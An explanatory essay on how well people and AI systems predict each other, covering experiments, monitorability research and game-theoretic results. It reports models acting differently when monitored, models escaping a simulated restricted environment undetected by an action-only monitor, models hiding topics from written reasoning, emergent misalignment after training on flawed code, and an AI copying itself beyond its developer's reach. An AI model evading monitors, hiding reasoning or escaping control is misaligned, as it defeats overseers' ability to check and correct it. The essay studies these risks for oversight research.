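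In an experiment on Spotify, David Holtz and colleagues (2020) recommended podcasts to some users based on their own tastes, and showed others the podcasts that were popular among similar users. The personalised recommendations increased the number of podcasts people streamed by about 29%, but reduced the variety of each person's listening by about 11.5%. Narrower listening is probably easier to predict, although the experiment didn't measure this.

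The experiment also doesn't show that the system narrowed people's listening in order to predict them better. A recommender trained only to predict the next click from past records gains nothing by changing its users, but one trained to maximise its reward over weeks can gain from it, because today's recommendation can affect later clicks. In simulations by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), recommenders of the second kind learned to shift users' preferences. Real recommendations don't always make people's choices narrower than they would otherwise be. University of Minnesota researchers found in 2014 that the range of films people watched on the film website MovieLens narrowed slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them.

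## How well people predict AI systems

Whether people's ability to predict AI can keep pace depends partly on how much access they have to the system. Most users can only go by its past behaviour, and in experiments they have predicted AI rather badly. Developers can also copy a system, rerun it and examine its internal workings, but some of these advantages are shrinking.

### An AI pilot and a human pilot

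Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, compared how well people predict an AI and a person doing the same task. They had 119 students play lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. After 30 practice rounds, each student watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped between half and three-quarters of the way through, and the student guessed whether the ship would land safely. Students could earn money for correct guesses, but they didn't find out after each landing whether they had been right.

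Students who knew which pilot was the AI predicted correctly about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the human. The gap was similar when they didn't know, so the label "AI" didn't cause it. A difference in ability didn't cause it either, because the researchers had chosen recordings in which both pilots succeeded equally often. The AI was probably harder to predict because it flew differently. It tended to come down outside the flags and then slide along the ground between them, while people usually steadied the ship over the middle before descending.

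The students' 59% accuracy in predicting the AI's landings was slightly below the base rate: 60% of the recorded landings succeeded, so always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time. The students could tell the AI's good landings from its bad ones to some extent, as they predicted success for 62% of the successes and 46% of the failures. With the human pilot, however, they beat the base rate by 8 points.

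The students also didn't notice the difference, and estimated that they had guessed right about equally often for both pilots. Most estimated their accuracy fairly well, but the better players were overconfident. Students whose practice landings succeeded 10 percentage points more often rated their accuracy about 2 points higher, although they were no more accurate. Being good at a task may therefore be a poor qualification for supervising an AI that does it differently.

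The AI in this experiment was a small neural network, not a language model. The students might have learned its style if they had received feedback. The experiment can't show that AI predicts people better than people predict AI, because no AI predicted the students' landings.

### Expecting AI to choose as people would

A later experiment found a similar weakness with a language model. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when acting for a busy user. They could read the chatbot's exact instructions, and they earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was GPT-4o. Some of the averages were:

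| Decision | People's choice | People's prediction of GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a game where cheating always pays more | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

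He and colleagues measured how far people had anticipated the difference between themselves and GPT-4o with

r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|),

where P is people's average prediction, Y is GPT-4o's average choice and X is people's own average choice. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means that people predicted exactly what they would do themselves. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Even these are slightly generous, because the measure ignores direction. On the bet, people expected GPT-4o to take more risk than they did, when it took much less, and they still scored 0.15.

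People also expected the chatbot to share their own tastes. For every 10 extra tokens that someone gave to the stranger, they predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. A second group of 300 people, who predicted other people's choices, made this mistake to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much closer to the truth. For example, they expected others to give 24 tokens, and the real average was 20. Assuming that others are like oneself is a reasonable way to predict people, but it fails with a system that differs from people in ways the predictor hasn't learned.

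Participants with more experience of AI predicted GPT-4o no better than the rest. This partly supports the premise that people will not keep pace, although ordinary chatbot use rarely shows how a model would split 100 tokens. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, but they think the habit of projecting one's own tastes onto AI will last longer, because people with different tastes will still make different predictions about the same model.

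Chatbots were found earlier to overestimate how many steps ahead people think, whereas people in the guessing game expected a chatbot to think no further ahead than they did themselves. The experiment provides half of a fair test of how well people and AI predict each other. The other half would be to ask GPT-4o what the 300 people chose and score its answers in the same way.

### From one answer to the next

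In everyday use, people more often need to predict whether a chatbot will get something right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, used them to train a program that predicts people's revisions, and compared the expectations it predicted with the actual performance of eight models.

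The best model depended on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good. It is then worth relying on the model only if the probability of a right answer is at least

α / (1 + α),

which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. For users with the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models, scoring 0.569 out of 1. At the 99% threshold it came last, with 0.379, although the best model scored only 0.392. People who saw a large model do something impressive tended to trust it too much on other questions. The open model Llama-2 70B, for instance, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic.

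These models are old, and current ones rarely fail at basic arithmetic, but the problem doesn't depend on that particular weakness. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is better, but a user who concludes that it knows all of mathematics will rely on it for problems it gets wrong. People are even less likely to expect this pattern because they tend to assume that an AI that is good at one task is good at others. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), they keep assuming this even after seeing evidence against it.

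In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The study was small, but an explanation that increases confidence with little gain in accuracy could be worse than none for someone who has to decide when to check a model's work.

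Some people seem to be better than others at working out what an AI knows. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average, and working with a much weaker Llama model raised them by 16. People whose messages showed more attention to what the AI knew and needed to be told gained more from it, but were no better at solving problems alone. This suggests that predicting AI draws on a different skill from solving problems. However, the researchers inferred that skill from the wording of people's messages, so the result doesn't show how accurately even the best of them could predict a model.

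### What specialists can and cannot foresee

Developers can predict a model's average performance remarkably well. The usual measure is its loss, which is the penalty used to score Centaur, averaged over every word in a large body of text. As developers use more computing power, C, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve,

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c,

where a, b and c are numbers that they estimate from small models. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The average is predictable because it covers so many words that oddities cancel out.

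Predicting test scores at a future date is harder, because it also requires foreseeing new methods and spending. In 2021, professional forecasters hired by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%.

Neither kind of forecast shows what a model will do in a particular situation, and specialists have had some bad surprises there. In a well-known example from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, without labelling the code as flawed. The new model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also praised Nazis and suggested poisoning a husband in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set.

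Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the researchers found this by accident. They asked the model to rate how well its values matched people's, and began looking for wider problems only when it gave itself 40 out of 100. Before publishing, they also asked other AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that these specialists rated the real results as highly surprising. Rating surprise is easier than making a forecast, and it doesn't produce a probability that can be scored. But the survey recorded the experts' views before they could have read about the result, which makes it harder to say afterwards that they should have seen it coming.

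The effect remained hard to predict even after researchers knew about it. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the same model, showed almost none of it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to stop the bad behaviour almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the bad behaviour could return in the same models.

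This research also shows how people can learn to predict such surprises. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to the effect, and that it usually appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Developers can therefore predict roughly when the risk is greatest, and can often avoid it by stopping training earlier. These surprises may happen more because the science is young than because people's ability to predict AI is permanently limited. But models change quickly, so researchers may not understand one generation's surprises until the next is already in use.

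### The argument that superintelligence is unpredictable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued that there is a permanent limit. In 2019 he offered a short proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself, by predicting each one and copying it.
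3. This would make her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The proof shows at most that she cannot predict all of the system's decisions. She might still predict most of them, including its answer to 7 + 5. The proof also assumes that if she could make the same decisions as the system, she would be as smart as it is, which is doubtful. If she had a copy of the system, she could give it the same question and read the answer without being clever. The copy would be doing the predicting, as Yampolskiy could reply, but she would still know in advance what the system was going to do, which is what she needs in order to stop it.

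People can sometimes foresee a result without foreseeing the steps to it. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who helped popularise the idea that superintelligence would make the future unknowable, found that he could not write convincingly about characters much smarter than himself. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can say exactly what a much smarter mind will do, since anyone who could predict every move the chess champion Garry Kasparov makes would play as well as Kasparov. But he adds that a weak player can still predict with great confidence that Kasparov will beat an amateur.

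The result of a game can be far easier to predict than the moves that lead to it. If a champion has five equally good moves at each of 40 turns, the chance of guessing every move he makes is (1/5)⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁸, while the chance that he beats an amateur is close to 1. As the champion gets better, his moves may become harder for the amateur to predict and the result easier.

This works only because everyone knows a chess player is trying to win. Someone who didn't know that Kasparov had agreed to lose would get the result wrong as well as the moves, and his skill would make the loss more certain. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore shifts the problem from predicting an AI's actions to knowing its goals. A very capable system with goals known to be harmless could be safe to rely on, even if nobody understood its methods. If people were wrong about the goals, its abilities would make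 the outcome worse and probably harder to reverse. Betley's experiment is a warning because the researchers had chosen every training example themselves and still didn't know how the model would behave outside the task.

The proof also doesn't cover systems below superintelligence. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. Today's AI systems fall somewhere between the two, so experiments are needed to find out how well people can predict them.

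### Copying and rerunning

Engineers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, each time as if it were the first. Nobody can do this with a person, who will remember the question, get bored or grow suspicious. If a model behaves in a certain way with probability p, then n separate runs will estimate p with a typical error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model shows a behaviour in 20% of runs, engineers can estimate that rate from a thousand runs with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. They can also change one word of the prompt and run the model again to find out what the behaviour depends on. A company can show slightly different pages to millions of customers, but it can't show two versions to the same customer in the same state of mind.

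Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 100,000, a thousand test runs have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. In a service with a million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Testers also need to know roughly what to test. They can run a copy of a model to see what it will do with a given input, but nobody knows in advance everything that users will type or that an agent will find on the internet.

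Tests also become a weaker guide to how a model will behave in real use if the model can recognise them, because it may act differently when tested, as people do when they know someone is watching. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them. Developers can still learn from bad behaviour in a test, but they have less reason than before to be reassured by good behaviour.

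### Reading a model's reasoning and internals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, often contains a plan, so a reader can see what the model is about to do. People have no comparable access to each other's reasoning.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability roughly as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, the institute published a study of whether monitoring would get harder, based partly on interviews with 25 experts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) followed in December with results from AISI's tests of new models. It reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The specialists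 had therefore predicted the direction of change correctly but underestimated how fast some of these properties would weaken.

One cause is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. People who read a model's written reasoning can't see the steps it takes without writing them down. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although this is still difficult for them when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in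 ordinary use.

Monitoring only a model's actions is a weaker substitute for reading its reasoning. 凤凰网 also describes a test in which models tried to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

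AI models' reasoning is readable partly by luck. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) endorses an earlier argument that people have readable reasoning through "good fortune rather than inevitability". Developers began to train models to reason in words because it improved their answers, and the words happened to be readable. Training can accidentally spoil this, for example by rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks. Developers may be able to avoid some of the loss because they choose how to train models, but they will be tempted by methods that make models cheaper or more capable, even if those methods make reasoning harder to read.

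Developers can also see more of a model's reasoning than their customers can. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. The same model would therefore have a different position on Loewith's map for the company that built it than for nearly everyone else.

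Research on models' internal numbers gives some reason for optimism. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes small programs that read a model's internal numbers after it receives a prompt and forecast what those numbers will be while it answers. Probes, like those that detect a chatbot's estimate of its user's age, can then use the forecast to predict how the model will behave before it produces a word. In all four groups of tests, probes using the best forecasts predicted behaviour on new prompts better than probes applied directly to the prompt, though some of the improvements were small. A method like this doesn't require the model to write down its reasoning, but someone must decide which behaviours to look for and collect examples of them, so it is unlikely to catch behaviour that nobody has thought of.

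The balance between these trends is still unclear. Written reasoning is useful now because any reader can understand it, and it can reveal a plan nobody was looking for. Internal measurements can work when there is no written reasoning, but so far people can use them only for narrower questions.

### Using AI to predict AI

A model can write far more reasoning than people have time to read, so developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AI might also help people foresee problems before a model exists. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tested whether AI could predict surprises like the one Betley and colleagues found. They trained 17 models on 32 sets of data and measured whether each became more prone to any of 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception.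 A forecaster had to predict the result from the training data and a description of the model.

People can't yet learn what a model will do simply by asking it. Leading models did about as well as guessing when asked directly which cases in a test would go wrong. Half of the cases did, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Models did worse than chance when each was asked to predict the effects of its own training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve, although newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones.

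A system that Chen and colleagues built for the purpose did much better, with 69.7%. It uses GPT-5 to read the training data and then combines four numbers in the formula

P(bad behaviour increases) = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b).

Here α is how often that kind of behaviour appeared in earlier training runs, γ is how strongly the data push towards it, B is the data's strongest push towards any of the 16 kinds, and b is how often the model already behaved that way. The weights w come from the earlier runs. The formula depends almost entirely on B, which fits the idea that bad examples make a model worse in general, whatever the examples are about.

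The system's forecasts are useful but far from precise. Bad behaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have given an average squared error of about 0.172. The system's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower. Chen and colleagues measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does in a real conversation. They tested no human forecasters, so the results don't show whether a specialist who read the same data would do better.

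If an engineer uses such a system to predict that a training run will go wrong, it seems reasonable to call the prediction hers, just as a meteorologist's forecast is still hers when a computer does the calculations. The engineer chose the question, can compare past forecasts with what happened, and can decide not to go ahead. By the same rule, when a company uses AI to predict its customers, the prediction would belong to the company, and Loewith's comparison between people and AI would become a comparison between people with better and worse tools. Reporting two scores for each side's predictions, with and without the other's help, would keep the two comparisons separate.

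For control, people's score with help matters more, provided they have good reason to trust the helper. They don't need to understand how it works if they can check its record, as Chen and colleagues did by testing their system on models more capable than those it had learned from. But that record is much less informative about events that have never happened, or about models far more capable than any in the record. A helper trained in much the same way as the model it monitors might also miss the same things. In those cases, people would be relying on warnings from an AI system they cannot predict either.

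## When each side predicts the other

In most of the experiments described so far, one side predicted the other, and the side being predicted did not react to this. But people and AI systems can each react to what they expect the other to do. If the side that is easier to predict could always make itself harder to predict, a reversal would tend to correct itself. The fourth premise of the argument about control is that this correction does not happen on its own.

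### Matching pennies

The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. One player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and the other guesses which. The guesser wins 1 point from the chooser for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. A guesser who is right with probability *p* therefore gains, on average,

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

points per round. At 70% accuracy this is 0.4 points, or 40 points over a hundred rounds.

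If the chooser tosses a fair coin instead of placing it, the guesser, however clever, will be right half the time and gain nothing on average. Choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Here it is purely defensive, because the chooser also gains nothing on average and gives up the chance to outwit a poor guesser.

A player who chooses heads and tails equally often can still be predictable. Suppose someone picks heads half the time but switches sides after 60% of rounds. A guesser who always predicts a switch will be right 60% of the time and gain an average of 0.2 points a round.

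### How well people randomise

*Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* describes many experiments in which people who tried to produce random sequences alternated more often than chance would. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) point out that people are also inconsistent when consistency would serve them better, and argue that both problems come from the same mental process, which people use to reason about probabilities.

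A very simple machine can exploit such habits. In 1953, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote a memo about a machine at Bell Labs that played matching pennies against people. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes the memo's opening, which contrasts the mathematician John von Neumann's solution to the game, playing at random, with Edgar Allan Poe's account of a schoolboy who wins by judging how his opponents think. Shannon considered his machine closer to Poe's method.

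Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reproduces the machine's rules. The machine tracked whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed sides in between, which gives eight situations. For each one, it recorded whether the player then repeated the last choice or switched. If the player had done the same thing twice in a situation, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise, it played at random.

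A player who knew these rules could beat the machine by doing the same thing twice in a given situation, then the opposite the next two times it came up, and so on. The machine would be wrong every time it relied on a pattern and would break even when it played at random, so she would win about 75% of rounds. But she would have to keep track of all eight situations in her head. The machine had an advantage only over people who didn't know its rules or couldn't keep track of the situations.

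In a recent version of this contest, Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021, *Characterizing human random-sequence generation*) had students play 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that looked for patterns in their choices. Only 3 of 51 students beat it. The researchers told another 48 that the program would try to predict them and that they had to be as random as possible, but only 4 won.

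The program needed only a small advantage to win so often. Students started with 100 points and finished with 76 to 79 on average, so they lost about 0.11 or 0.12 points a round. In matching pennies, a player would win that much by guessing correctly about 56% of the time. The program also got a free point whenever a student responded too slowly, so the average loss is a better guide to its advantage than the number of winners.

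The students' choices looked random on the researchers' main test, which measured how far a compression program could shorten the sequence. The program they played against could still predict them, possibly because it also used who had won each round, while the test used only the choices. A person's behaviour can therefore pass a general test of randomness and still be predictable to an opponent with more information.

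A third group of students had to predict the computer instead, which cycled through rock, paper and scissors about 90% of the time. A player who spotted this pattern at once could have gained about 170 points. The students gained 40 on average, and 11 of the 42 failed to win. They had only half a second to respond in each round, but the result suggests that people can be slow to exploit even a very predictable machine.

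People do better in some other experiments. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* reports that players in simple games, as a group, chose almost at random, with a slight preference for certain options, even though their opponent wasn't trying to exploit them. But group averages can hide individual habits, which a personal predictor would use.

The weakness is also easy to fix, since anyone can randomise with a coin or a phone, but remembering to do it is harder. The students in the experiment by Wong and colleagues became less random again as soon as the game ended.

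### Random checks

Random choice can also help people oversee a system that predicts them better than they predict it. Suppose an inspector can check only some of what another party does. The other party gains *g* from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses *L* if the inspector catches it. If the inspector checks with probability *q*, a violation is worth

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*

on average. This is negative whenever

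*q* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 9, checking slightly more than 10% of the time is enough. The inspector can announce this rate in advance, because the other party still can't tell when the inspector will check. Security agencies use the same idea. In 2007, for example, Los Angeles International Airport began using software to randomise its police checkpoints.

The calculation assumes that every check on a violation finds it. If checks find only a share *d* of the violations they examine, the required rate of checking rises to *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*)). In the example, checks that catch half of violations must happen 20% of the time, and if they catch less than a tenth, even checking everything isn't enough. The checks must also look like ordinary use, which is a problem with AI models that behave differently when they detect monitoring.

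The most important assumption is that the penalty matters to the party facing it. A company will usually care about a large fine, but an AI system will treat retraining or shutdown as a loss only if it has goals that these would frustrate and considers this when it acts. A system might also put itself beyond punishment through some violations, for instance by copying itself to computers its developer couldn't reach. The gain could then be far larger than the penalty. If *g* is 99 and *L* is 1, the inspector has to check 99% of the time.

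Deterrence also doesn't prevent mistakes. A system that misunderstands its instructions doesn't expect to break them, so the threat of a penalty won't change what it does. Random checks will still find some of its errors, but only in proportion to how often people check.

### Why rational opponents may never learn to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that two opponents may not get better at predicting each other the longer they play, even if both are perfectly rational.

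In their example, two people, Ann and Ben, play matching pennies every day, and the loser buys the winner a treat. Ann wins if the coins match, and gets an ice cream for two heads or a milkshake for two tails. Ben wins if they differ, and gets a coke or a bag of crisps. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

Suppose Ben seems to be alternating, so Ann predicts tails and decides to play tails. If Ben foresees this, he plays heads, and her prediction is wrong. Whenever both settle on a definite choice in this way, at least one has predicted badly. Both can predict well only if at least one randomises and the other correctly estimates the odds.

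But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both choices are exactly equally good, and otherwise always picks the better one. Suppose Ben expects Ann to play heads with probability 0.127. He will randomise only if

0.127 *u*(buying an ice cream) + 0.873 *u*(eating crisps) = 0.127 *u*(drinking a coke) + 0.873 *u*(buying a milkshake),

where *u* is how much he values each result. If his tastes could be any numbers within some range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. On any given day, then, at least one of the two is predicting badly.

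This version assumes that Ann and Ben think only about today's game. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead, under certain conditions. The players' interests must be almost completely opposed, and every solution of the game must involve randomising among all the options. Each player must also have small private differences in how much they value the results, and must learn about the other only from the other's actions. Under these conditions, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero.

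The theorem suggests that intelligence and practice won't necessarily make both opponents good predictors. But it doesn't show which of them will fail, so one side could still have a lasting advantage. Its assumptions also fit people and AI rather poorly. People aren't perfectly rational, and Shannon's machine worked because of their habits. Developers can copy a model and examine its internals, so they don't have to learn about it only from its actions. Foster and Young add that an outside observer may still find regularities in the game, such as how often each player chooses heads over a year.

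### Why two predictors cannot both be perfect

A second theorem applies however much computing power the two sides have. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device as anything that someone can set up to address a question and that then answers yes or no. A weather computer and the scientist who uses it would count. One device can infer another if, for every question about the other's answer, it has a setup that guarantees a correct reply. Wolpert proved that if every setup of one device can be combined with every setup of the other, at most one of them can infer the other.

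The proof is short. Set up the first device to answer "Is the second device's answer yes?" and the second to answer "Is the first device's answer no?" Write yes as 1 and no as −1, and let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the two answers. If both devices are right, then

*y*₁ = *y*₂ and *y*₂ = −*y*₁,

so *y*₁ = −*y*₁, which is impossible for 1 or −1. Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven depended on how long each side needs to calculate, but this proof doesn't depend on how the devices reach their answers.

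Wolpert also found a limit for imperfect predictors. It uses the same score as matching pennies, 2*p* − 1, averaged over the two questions a device might have to answer. In the simplest case, each device has two equally likely setups, and the setup of one reveals nothing about the setup of the other. Their scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, must then satisfy

*s*₁ × *s*₂ ≤ 1/4.

Both devices could score 0.5, which means being right 75% of the time. If one were always right, the other could score at most 0.25, or 62.5% accuracy.

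This rules out perfect mutual prediction, but it allows predictive equilibrium, because both sides can be equally imperfect. It also allows an extreme reversal. Wolpert notes that at most one freely configurable device could infer all the others, and jokingly calls this a "monotheism theorem". The limit on mutual prediction probably has little practical effect for people and AI, because the contradiction arises only when each device's answer concerns the other's answer. Most of what a company wants to know about its customers, such as which shoes they will buy, doesn't depend on what they have predicted about its software.

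### When being predictable helps

Unlike in matching pennies, a good prediction benefits both players when they want the same thing. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet but forgotten whether they said the station or the café. Each gains 1 point if they meet and loses 1 if they don't. If one friend predicts where the other will go with accuracy *p*, and goes there, each gains 2*p* − 1 points on average, the same formula as in matching pennies. At 70% accuracy, each gains 0.4 points on average. If the other friend chooses by tossing a coin, the average gain is zero for both.

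Only one of the friends needs to predict well. If she always goes to the café, he can learn this and meet her there, even if she has no idea what he will do. A large predictive imbalance can therefore be harmless between parties with the same aims. Developers also have a reason to make AI systems behave regularly, since predictable systems are easier to work with.

Many real situations mix shared and opposed interests. If a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians, they can cross safely, but they can also hold it up by stepping out whenever they like. Game theorists often study such situations with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other, but each does best by betraying a partner who cooperates.

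Knowing more about the other player can make the outcome of this game worse. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits. The agents had to work out from the play whom they were facing, and they learned to cooperate. When the researchers told the agents who their opponent was, or trained them only against other learning agents, the agents ended up betraying each other.

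Weis and colleagues argue that agents which have to learn about an opponent during a game also adapt to it, so each can influence the other. They argue that these attempts at influence, a kind of mutual extortion, lead to cooperation. Agents that already know their opponent have less reason to adapt. The experiment used small networks trained on a single game, so people and chatbots may behave differently, but it does show that having more information about the other side doesn't necessarily help either side.

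### Adapting to a central predictor

People who want to avoid prediction often still need to coordinate. Protesters, for example, may want to find each other without the police knowing where they will be. If each protester chose a street by tossing a coin, the police couldn't predict where they would go, but the protesters couldn't find each other either.

In *Adversarial Dynamics in Centralized Versus Decentralized Intelligent Systems*, Brinkmann, Cebrian and Pescetelli (2023) simulated this problem with 40 agents in a network. In each of 20 rounds, every agent picked one of four colours and earned a point if none of its neighbours picked the same one. A predictor earned a point for each colour it guessed correctly, and each side lost what the other gained. Both sides were neural networks that kept learning over thousands of games. The table shows averages for the last 1,000 games.

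| Predictor | Accuracy of predictions | Agents that differed from all their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 25% | 85% |
| One model, with a copy for each agent | 24% | 65% |
| A separate model for each agent | 40% | 58% |
| One model that saw all the agents at once | 46% | 69% |

Against copies of a single model, the agents reduced its accuracy to no better than chance. They seem to have found patterns that their neighbours could follow but the predictor couldn't. They weren't choosing at random, because random agents would have differed from their neighbours only 42% of the time. But only 65% of agents coordinated successfully against the copied model, compared with 85% when the predictor was only guessing.

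The agents' sequences of colours also became much more varied than those of agents facing random guesses, but different agents increasingly used the same mix of sequences. Brinkmann and colleagues had not expected the agents to become more alike, since a group might seem harder to predict if its members behaved differently.

The agents found it harder to escape a predictor that could adapt to them individually. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that highly personalised algorithms could therefore be more dangerous than a general model that everyone shares. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference disappeared when the networks learned faster. The simulation also involved no people, and its agents could practise for thousands of games with a clear score after every round, which few people facing a real predictor could do.

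People sometimes adapt to stronger machines. Antikythera describes Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo, in which AlphaGo's 37th move in one game puzzled experts and Lee's 78th move in a later game was just as unconventional. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research showing that professional Go players improved by playing against an open-source program based on AlphaGo. But the best programs remained much stronger than the best people. Two sides can both improve by adapting to each other without the gap between them closing.

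### What favours equilibrium or a reversal

Whether such reactions keep the two sides level depends mainly on six conditions.

| Condition | Favours equilibrium | Favours a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Each side has a long record of how the other behaves | A company has years of a user's messages, and she sees only its system's replies |
| Speed of updating | People have time to learn a system's habits | The system changes before people have learned them |
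| Computing power | People have AI tools of their own | Only the system's owner can run powerful predictors |
| Openness to inspection | Developers and outside testers can examine the system | The system's workings are secret or too hard to interpret |
| Ability to randomise | People can leave the choice to chance at little cost | People have to choose consistently, or coordinate with others |
| Aims | The system works better if people can predict it | The system or its owner gains by surprising people |

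People's greatest advantage is probably that they can inspect AI systems by copying and rerunning them, which nobody can do with a person. Access to data tends to favor AI, and that advantage can grow, because a service that predicts its users well attracts more of them, and they supply more data. Developers also have some control over how quickly models are replaced, since they can keep an old model available while people learn how a new one behaves.

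Wider access to computing power would reduce the gap between companies and users, but it might also make everyone less predictable. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* describes a simulation in which agents competed for a resource. A few agents that looked ahead did better than the many that didn't. When most agents looked ahead, the ones that looked ahead more got less of the resource, and the system rarely settled down. If everyone had an AI assistant that anticipated everyone else's, the assistants might similarly make each other's predictions wrong.

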